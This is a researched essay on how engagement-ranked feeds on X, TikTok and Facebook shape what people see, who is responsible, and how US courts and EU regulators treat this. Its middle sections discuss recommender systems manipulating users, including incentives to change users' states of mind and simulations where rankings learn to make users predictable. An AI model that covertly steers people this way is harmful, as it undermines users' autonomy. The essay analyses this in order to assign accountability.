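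Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feeds on average, so the overall increase of 23.3% added three or four per hundred posts. Toxic posts made up only 3.9%, so their 39.2% increase across all accounts added about one and a half per hundred.

All the accounts were new, and X may treat established users differently. The month was also unusual for American politics. The algorithmic feed includes posts from strangers, so these figures reflect both which posts X chose and how it ranked them.

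The chronological feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, while real users in the 2023 experiment saw more than twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The model had chosen whom each account followed from a page of X's suggestions. Those suggestions may have leaned right, the model may have chosen differently from real people, or the mix of personas may explain the difference. If the suggestions did lean right, the amplification figures would not capture that slant, because they measure only the difference between the two feeds.

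Twitter's algorithm tended to favor the mainstream right even before Musk bought the company. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and his colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, used that group in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022) to measure how much the algorithm amplified politicians' tweets in 2020. In every country they studied except Germany, six of the seven, it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, it amplified Conservative politicians' tweets by 167% and Liberals' by 43%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

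Musk bought the company in October 2022, so he can't have created the tilt that existed in 2020, but he could have kept or strengthened it. X has also replaced its ranking models since then, so the tilt in 2024 may have a different cause.

### Musk, the weights or the users

The tilt could come from the owner's wishes, from the engagement weights or from what users themselves react to. These explanations make different predictions.

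| Explanation | When the tilt should change | Which post ranks higher if the software predicts the same reactions to both |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's wishes | After the owner intervenes | The right-leaning post |
| The engagement weights | When the company changes the weights | Neither |
| Users' own engagement | When users start reacting to different posts | Neither |

Musk has intervened in Twitter's ranking at least once, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. In February 2023, one of his posts about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden. Platformer reported that engineers then multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. If that is right, the aim was to increase his reach, but that doesn't mean he ordered the same for conservatives in general.

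The code that Twitter published the following month contained labels that marked whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Engineers said they used the labels only to measure how changes affected different groups, and the company soon deleted them. The labels are ambiguous evidence of intent, because a company would have to sort authors by party whether it wanted to prevent political bias or create it.

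The Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic looked for a change around 13 July 2024, the day Musk endorsed Trump. After that date, Musk's posts got 138% more views and 238% more reposts, larger increases than other prominent accounts had. But a gunman shot at Trump that same day, which gave people reason to pay more attention to politics and to Musk. Reposts per view also rose by about 42%, when they should have fallen if the feed had only shown his posts to more people who were less interested in them.

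Graham and Andrejevic's comparison of the parties gives more reason for suspicion. Republican-leaning accounts gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones but did not gain likes or reposts, as one would expect if the feed showed their posts to more people without the posts becoming more popular. But the comparison covered only a small number of prominent accounts, and X's view counts include views outside the "For You" feed.

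The weights could favour the right without anyone mentioning politics, if conservative posts attract more of the reactions that count most. The high weight X gave to replies is the obvious candidate, because liberals who argue with conservative posts may then see more of them. The steep rise in toxic posts for left-leaning accounts fits this explanation. But the same ranking should also show right-leaning people plenty of provocative posts from the left. Instead, it showed them 17% fewer left-leaning posts and no increase in toxic posts, so the weights can explain the tilt only if the two sides behave differently.

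The automated accounts in Morosini and colleagues' audit also couldn't write replies, so their own arguments can't have caused the tilt. However, opening the replies to a post may have signalled interest, and the software could have predicted that the accounts would argue because similar users did. X has cut the reply weight, so if replies were responsible, a repeat of the audit should now find a smaller tilt. This test would be imperfect because X has also changed its models.

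The audit is strong evidence against the simplest version of the third explanation, that X gives each side what it likes. Left-leaning accounts got almost as large an increase in right-leaning posts as right-leaning accounts did. Morosini and colleagues conclude that the ranking promotes right-leaning content regardless of the user's politics.

A feed that ranks posts by overall popularity can favor conservative posts without any political instruction. Posts in the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds. Habib and colleagues found that X's home page responded only weakly to what an individual user did. If conservative posts were getting the most reactions, as they may well have been in the weeks after Trump's victory, such a feed would show more of them to people of all persuasions. The November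 audit can't show whether the cause was popularity or a deliberate preference.

Musk may also have influenced what was popular. After he bought Twitter, some liberals left, and the company began to favour posts by paying subscribers. If those subscribers leaned right, the rule would have had a political effect. He might have welcomed that effect, or even chosen the rule because of it, but the code would not show his motive.

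Habib and colleagues also found in their 2024 study that X gave political posts less influence over the home page than other posts. In November of that year, the feed amplified political posts by 14.2%. X may have changed its treatment of politics in between. But the earlier study measured how the feed responded to a user's actions, and the later one measured what the feed contained, so both findings could be true of the same system.

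X's records could largely settle whether the company intended these effects. Researchers could check whether posts from opposing sides got the same rank when the software had predicted the same reactions to them. They could also rescore old feeds with different weights, and compare the dates of all ranking changes with the dates of Musk's requests. Published code can't replace these tests because, as Morosini and colleagues point out, the model may have learned a slant that doesn't appear in the code.

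On present evidence, users' reactions and the way X weighs them explain more of the tilt than Musk's wishes do, mainly because the tilt existed before he bought the company. Evidence that he boosted conservatives in general is circumstantial. But Twitter announced in October 2021 that its algorithm favoured the right, so whoever has run the company since then could have known about it. At the least, the company discovered the tilt and didn't remove it.

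### What investigators are looking for

French prosecutors can seize records that researchers never see. They have been investigating X since early 2025, after complaints from members of parliament (Morales, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*, 2026). Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026. The suspected offences include boosting far-right content (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026).

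Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May, the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges were taking over the case (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any trial. Musk had denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the case politically motivated. In late August 2026, Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for a formal investigation of Musk (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026).

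The French case now also covers suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images and sexual deepfakes made by X's chatbot, Grok, so charges could follow without any finding about the ranking. AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the French foreign minister accused Musk of orchestrating harassment campaigns against European leaders. Even if true, this would not by itself show that he manipulated the ranking, because he has 241.5 million followers on X and can campaign against a politician without changing the algorithm.

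The European Union has been examining X's recommender since December 2023 under its Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It extended the investigation in January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026) to cover the effects of X's newer recommender, which is based on Grok (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The EU has already fined X €120 million, but for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and giving researchers too little access to data (IT-Online). In July 2026, the Commission approved X's action plan for complying with EU rules (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). Neither the fine nor the plan shows that X's feed has an unlawful political slant.

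On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the law by drawing people into rabbit holes. The Commission uses the term for repeated videos on the same subject, such as sadness or body image, whether or not they become more extreme. It said TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but the company hadn't analysed them properly or set up adequate safeguards (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

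If the Commission is right, TikTok foresaw part of the harm and accepted it, or at least did too little about it. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*) and can still respond before the final decision. It has added a "not interested" button, which the Commission considers ineffective. That disagreement is partly about intention, because it matters whether TikTok believes the button works.

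### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

Sometimes people outside the company intend the effects. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first in Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote, though most polls had put him far behind. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the planned runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

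By then, the president had released intelligence documents about the campaign. According to the documents, a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them had existed since 2016 but had done little before those two weeks. One TikTok user had also paid $381,000 to others who promoted Georgescu, according to the documents. Coordinated accounts can exploit a ranking that learns from engagement. If enough of them like and comment on a video soon after it appears, the software may treat it as popular and recommend it to real people, whose reactions then spread it further.

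TikTok said it had removed several networks of fake accounts. Romania's national defence council accused the company of giving Georgescu preferential treatment by failing to label his videos as election material, which TikTok denied. None of this suggests that TikTok wanted him to win. The more plausible charge is that it foresaw this kind of manipulation, as any large platform must, and did too little to prevent it. The European Commission opened an investigation into this charge in December 2024.

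Who organised the campaign is disputed. The intelligence documents pointed to a foreign state and compared the methods with Russian ones, but they gave the public little proof, and Russia denied involvement. The Romanian news site Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for a TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu. Influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and many commenters named Georgescu. The party denied intending to support him. If Snoop's account is right, people who wanted a different result paid for part of the campaign. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu with offences against the constitutional order and described a Russian interference campaign. He denies wrongdoing.

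It is also unknown how many votes the campaign changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place. He would have missed the runoff if about one in six of his voters had stayed home, or if a smaller share had voted for the two candidates just behind him instead. TikTok may have swayed that many people, but many Romanians were also angry about prices and tired of the governing parties. View counts don't show how many viewers he persuaded and how many already agreed with him.

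TikTok's records could help answer part of the question. They should show how many views came from recommendations and how much the fake accounts' reactions raised the videos' scores. Engineers could then rerun the ranking without those reactions and estimate how many real people would have seen the Georgescu videos anyway.

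## Who is responsible when nobody intended the outcome

Investigators with all of a company's records might still find nobody who wanted a harmful effect. Engineers set a target, software learned to reach it, creators made what spread, and users reacted. Some researchers would say the purpose belonged to the system as a whole. Even if they are right, somebody has to be held responsible for the harm. American and European law differ on what a victim or a regulator must prove.

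### Whether a system can have a purpose

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, who describe platforms as machines with people inside them, define purpose in three steps. An agent is anything that can choose between actions that affect its surroundings. It is autonomous if its choices depend on its own internal state and past experience rather than on an outside controller. It has a goal if its choices reach some outcome more reliably than random choices would. None of this requires awareness. An ant colony has the goal of building a nest, and an American eel finds its own way to the Sargasso Sea, a destination it did not choose.

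By this definition, the system made up of YouTube and its viewers has the goal of keeping people watching. The company set that target, but it doesn't decide which video each person sees next. On a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, by contrast, an outside customer specifies every task. Cristianini and colleagues add that a system's goal can drift from what its designers intended, because new participants change how it behaves.

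The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". His principle is a good safeguard against taking mission statements at face value. Facebook said its 2018 ranking would bring friends and family closer together, but anyone following Beer would ignore the announcement and look at which posts the ranking promoted.

### Telling a goal from a side effect

Taken literally, Beer's principle makes every regular effect a purpose. A car warms the air around it far more reliably than a random heap of parts would, but that isn't what cars are for. The better-than-chance test has the same problem. X's algorithm kept people on the site longer and also showed them far fewer posts from news outlets. Both effects are too regular to be luck, so the test would count both as goals.

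A better test for a goal is whether the system adjusts to keep producing the effect when circumstances change. If someone opens a window, a boiler with a thermostat burns more gas to keep the room at 20 degrees. A car also warms the air around it, but it doesn't burn more fuel when a breeze carries the heat away. Keeping the room at that temperature is therefore the boiler's goal, while warming the air is only a side effect of the car. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) discusses a similar definition, in which an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

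By this test, the goal of most feeds is engagement, not usually anger. If calm posts started to get more replies than angry ones, a ranking that rewards replies would start to promote calm posts. Something like this happened in 2012, when clickbait lost its advantage on YouTube because the company stopped ranking by clicks.

The test also allows a system to have a goal that nobody set. Krueger and colleagues' simulations suggest that a company that keeps whichever ranking performs best may end up selecting rankings that change their users. If engineers blocked one way of making users more predictable and the selection process then produced another, making users predictable would count as a goal of that system, even if nobody planned it. Nobody has shown this happening in a real feed.

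Describing a feed as goal-driven doesn't excuse the people who run it, though it can be used that way. An executive who says that the algorithm was pursuing engagement leaves out who set that goal. A guard dog has goals of its own, but its owner is still responsible if it bites someone. If anything, the description draws attention to whoever sets the target, because banning one kind of provocative post will do little good if the software can reach the same target with another kind.

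### Four marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues asked when an AI system manipulates people without its designers intending it. They found that definitions of manipulation draw on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by diagramming causes and effects. The incentive exists if a path runs from the system's choices through the user's state of mind to the reward, though the system may never learn to act on it.

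A system has intent, whether or not it is conscious, if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition from criminal law with four conditions: the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from it.

Covertness is how unaware people are of the way the system is trying to change them. Under the definition described as the most recent, harm means that a person is worse off on balance than if the system had not acted.

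X's "For You" feed in 2023 makes a good test case, because researchers know more about it than about most feeds.

| Mark | Evidence from X's feed |
|---|---|
| Incentive | Clear for provoking replies, which carried a weight of 13.5. Uncertain for changing opinions |
| Intent | Arguable for replies. No evidence for opinions |
| Covertness | High. X had published much of its code, but few users could tell how the ranking affected them |
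| Harm | Mixed. The feed made people angrier and more anxious, but also happier |

Under the criminal-law definition, the feed intends a user's reply in a thin sense. The software could have shown a different post, it records whether the user replies, it predicts the chance of a reply, and a higher chance raises the post's score. But it doesn't predict whether the user will become angrier or more conservative, so it fails the third condition for those effects. The rightward shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured therefore doesn't qualify as manipulation if all four marks are necessary.

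Leaving out a criterion also causes problems, because the definition then covers too much. Without intent, it would cover a system that tried something harmful once, by chance. Without harm, it could cover software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if they know about it and don't accept it.

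Harm is probably the hardest mark to apply because it needs a baseline. The evidence on X's feed comes from comparing it with a chronological one, but the baseline could also be a rival's algorithm or no social media at all. People also disagree about whether a political shift to the right is harmful. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and whether they approve of a change after it has happened, but a company that earns money from users' time has an obvious reason not to ask.

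Other researchers treat hidden influence as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. X's feed would probably fall outside this definition, since the company says openly that it ranks by predicted reactions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, although it accepts that more covert influence is usually more manipulative.

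These definitions matter in law. The EU's AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative" techniques that have the objective or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. But a regulator would still have to decide what makes a technique purposeful when software has learned it from clicks.

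### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the underlying problem the responsibility gap. People usually blame someone for an outcome only if that person could have foreseen it and had some control over it. The makers of a learning machine can't foresee everything it will do, because its behaviour depends on what it learns after they release it. Blaming the machine itself makes little sense, so there seems to be nobody to blame for some of the harm it does.

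Feeds appear to be a clear case of an outcome that nobody intended. The engineer chose a weight for comments and never saw the insults it promoted. The user who answered one of those insults only wanted to win an argument. Cristianini and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to keep fake news off a system it can't steer, and whether it is reasonable to let such a system operate at all. The second question weakens the excuse that a feed is hard to control, because the company chooses to run it.

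In most real cases, a company is responsible for an effect if it controls the system's objective, knows about the effect, and can change it, even if nobody wanted or predicted the effect at the start. Facebook's treatment of the angry emoji meets all three conditions. The company set the emoji's weight in its feed ranking, knew by 2019 what kind of posts that weight promoted, and could change it at any time. From then until it cut the weight to zero, it was responsible for the effect, even if the original decision was an honest mistake.

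The same conditions explain why ordinary users bear much less of the responsibility. Someone who replies to a provocative post doesn't set the ranking weights, can't see the total effect of millions of replies and can't change it alone. Creators are in between. A politician who writes nastier posts because they get more attention knows what he is doing but controls only his own posts.

The three conditions together are sufficient for responsibility, but knowledge can't be necessary, because a company could then avoid responsibility by never measuring the effects of its ranking. A platform with billions of users and a large research staff ought to look for serious harm. Carroll and colleagues similarly write that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems act unpredictably.

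An effect can also be harder to change than it looks, as Brady and colleagues found when they tried to promote constructive posts. A company that gives up engagement may also lose users to a rival that doesn't, which is a good argument for rules that bind every company. Some changes are also political choices. Twitter knew in 2021 that its algorithm favoured the right, but correcting this would have meant deciding how much reach each side deserved. The company was still responsible for making that decision or explaining why it left the ranking alone.

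### Neutral machinery or the company's own speech

American courts have disagreed about whether a recommendation is a platform's own act. The Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State (ISIS) attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, partly because the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS content.

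The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in someone else's wrong, and the family had not alleged that the companies meant to help with the attack. Justice Clarence Thomas treated the algorithms as part of the platforms' infrastructure and wrote that they appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", because they matched any content with any user likely to view it. He also wrote, as Courthouse News reported, that the weaker the link between a company and an attack, the more evidence of intentional help a court should demand.

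The ruling is narrower than it may sound. Thomas was describing the algorithms as the family had presented them, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that different allegations and evidence might lead to a different result. An algorithm designed without regard to content can also still favour some content in practice, as research on X's feed shows. Even so, the trade publication Carrier Management (2023) suggested soon after the ruling that companies might use the "agnostic" passage to defend against claims that their platforms cause addiction.

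Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, a related case about ISIS videos on YouTube, a lower court ruled that this protection extends to recommendations, at least if the algorithm treats all content in a similar way, according to *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (Howe, 2023). The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the lower court was right about Section 230.

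A year later, the Third Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, took a different view in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother said TikTok had recommended a video of it on Nylah's "For You" page. A lower court had dismissed the case under Section 230, but the appeals court revived most of it. The judges held that Section 230 protects a company from claims about other people's speech but not about its own, and that TikTok's recommendation was its own "expressive activity".

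The ruling let Nylah's mother try to prove her case, but it didn't find TikTok liable for Nylah's death. The judges suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video herself, because TikTok would then have been acting more like a library. Search and feeds do differ in this way, though search engines also rank their results.

*Taamneh* and *Anderson* don't strictly contradict each other, because *Taamneh* was about whether the companies had knowingly helped terrorists, while *Anderson* was about whether TikTok was immune from being sued. A company could be responsible for its own recommendations without having aided a crime. But the rulings rest on very different views of what a recommendation is.

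Legal scholars and campaigners quickly attacked the reasoning in *Anderson*. In *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024), the law professor Eric Goldman argued that courts do no justice by holding the wrong party liable. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) contends that the judges reached the right result for doubtful reasons. A serious difficulty is that all publishers select and arrange what others have written. If doing so turns a post into the platform's own speech, little may remain of Section 230, which Congress passed to protect online publishers.

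Other courts have not followed *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the daughter of a man who died in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the gunman. In February 2025, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled that sorting and arranging other people's posts is part of publishing, so Section 230 protected Meta. Whether a lawsuit over the same recommendation reaches trial could therefore depend on whether it is filed in Pennsylvania or Virginia.

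### The question left open in Moody

The judges in *Anderson* relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, issued eight weeks earlier, in July 2024. Texas and Florida had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court said that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their content rules to their main feeds, much as a newspaper editor does when choosing opinion pieces. The First Amendment's protection of free speech therefore covers those choices, and a state can't override them simply to give the public a better balance of views.

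This affects some of the remedies researchers have tested. A platform may choose to promote posts that both parties value, but a law requiring it to do so for the sake of balance would probably fail.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond "solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of their own. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the privacy group EPIC, reads the ruling as protecting fairly little and notes that governments may still regulate curation for a valid reason other than balancing viewpoints. A commentator interviewed by First Amendment Watch took nearly the opposite view, that it is hard to imagine an algorithm that chooses content without any editorial decision.

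Real feeds don't fall clearly on either side of this line. X's model learns what to show from users' behaviour, but X also filters out rule-breaking posts and gives new authors a bonus. Its engagement weights are harder to classify. Somebody at X decided that a reply should count 27 times as much as a like, but that decision concerns people's reactions rather than what a post says. Courts might protect the filters as speech but treat the weights as ordinary product design.

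The answer matters to companies because each description of a feed helps them in one kind of case and hurts them in another.

| How a court sees the ranking | Helps the company | Hurts the company |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral machinery | It has not knowingly aided a user's crime (*Taamneh*) | It may lack free-speech protection (left open in *Moody*) |
| The company's own expression | A state can't dictate the mix of views (*Moody*) | It may lose immunity under Section 230 (*Anderson*) |

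The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* describes the second row as an inverse relationship, in which more protection under the First Amendment means less under Section 230. But companies might be protected either way. In July 2025, a New York appeals court dismissed claims that social media algorithms had radicalised the man who murdered ten people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. The majority held that Section 230 protected the companies, and that if the recommendations were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead. On that reasoning, a victim could rarely win a case about recommended posts, whatever the company knew.

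In September 2025, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of a law that restricts showing children personalised feeds without their parents' consent. The judges said that whether an algorithm is expressive, and so counts as speech, depends on how it works. If other courts agree, companies will have to disclose more about their rankings to claim constitutional protection.

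### The trials over addictive design

Thousands of American lawsuits now challenge the design of the platforms, which avoids the argument about recommended posts. Young people, school districts and states say that Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube built their products to encourage compulsive use, with features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The companies deny it.

The first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles ended in March 2026. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a jury can find it without deciding that anyone wanted to cause harm. This kind of claim fits cases where a company knew of a danger, or should have known, and did too little.

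In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube also appealed (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). A higher court may therefore have to decide whether claims about design fall outside Section 230.

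The companies have settled most of the cases that followed. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and settling claims by 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). Claims Journal reports that the settlement totals up to $18 billion and includes nearly every state and territory. The first school district due for trial settled with all the companies.

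A second Los Angeles trial, brought by two teenagers, began with jury selection on 28 October. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both of them. Meta settled with one just before the trial and, two days after it began, with the other. Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled on 2 November (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a separate case that stemmed from Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). Meta has said it will appeal.

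Settlements on this scale may change how platforms treat teenagers, but they leave the legal question undecided. The question is difficult because a feature such as endless scrolling does harm only in combination with the content people scroll through. The companies can therefore argue that these lawsuits are really about other people's posts. The plaintiffs can answer that a company that knows what its users find hard to resist should account for that when designing its product.

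The verdict is also weak evidence about the effects of feeds in general. The jury had to decide what had happened to one young woman's health, and she could have been badly harmed even if the average user was not. Experiments on feeds instead measure average effects across thousands of people, often on their political opinions.

### Europe's duty to look for harm

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company's responsibility depends less on what it intended than on whether it checked for risks. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" their services create once a year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and any actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, elections, public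 debate, public health, children or people's mental well-being.

The company must consider how its recommender system contributes to each risk, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce that risk, such as changing the ranking. Independent auditors check its compliance every year. The company must also explain the main factors in its recommendations, offer at least one version of its feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and give approved researchers access to data.

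Regulators can enforce these duties without showing that anyone intended the harm. If the Act had applied to Facebook in 2018, the company would probably have had to assess its new formula before launch. Once political parties complained that the formula rewarded attacks, Facebook would have found it difficult to leave that risk out of its next assessment. A company that avoids studying its own effects breaks this law, so it can no longer protect itself by not knowing about them.

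The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A platform that tested its ranking carefully and still missed a harmful effect would have a good defence against a fine.

TikTok has been the main test of these rules for addictive design. In 2024, it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos and liking posts. The Commission opened an investigation because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok withdrew the rewards and made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The Commission stopped the rewards within months, without proving that they had made anyone addicted.

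In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations together broke the Act. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, including children, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission took the same approach in its November finding about rabbit holes. Enforcement against X's ranking has moved more slowly.

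The Act's weakness is that it leaves much of the work to the companies. They write their own risk assessments, and the law doesn't define how much harm to public debate is too much. People with different politics will disagree about whether a feed that moves users slightly to the right has harmed an election or merely informed voters. Companies may also learn to write thorough assessments without seriously considering changes to their rankings.

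Better evidence would make the assessments harder to fake. If every large platform kept a random group of users on a chronological feed, as Twitter did from 2016, and surveyed them regularly, regulators could compare a company's account of its ranking with the ranking's actual effects.
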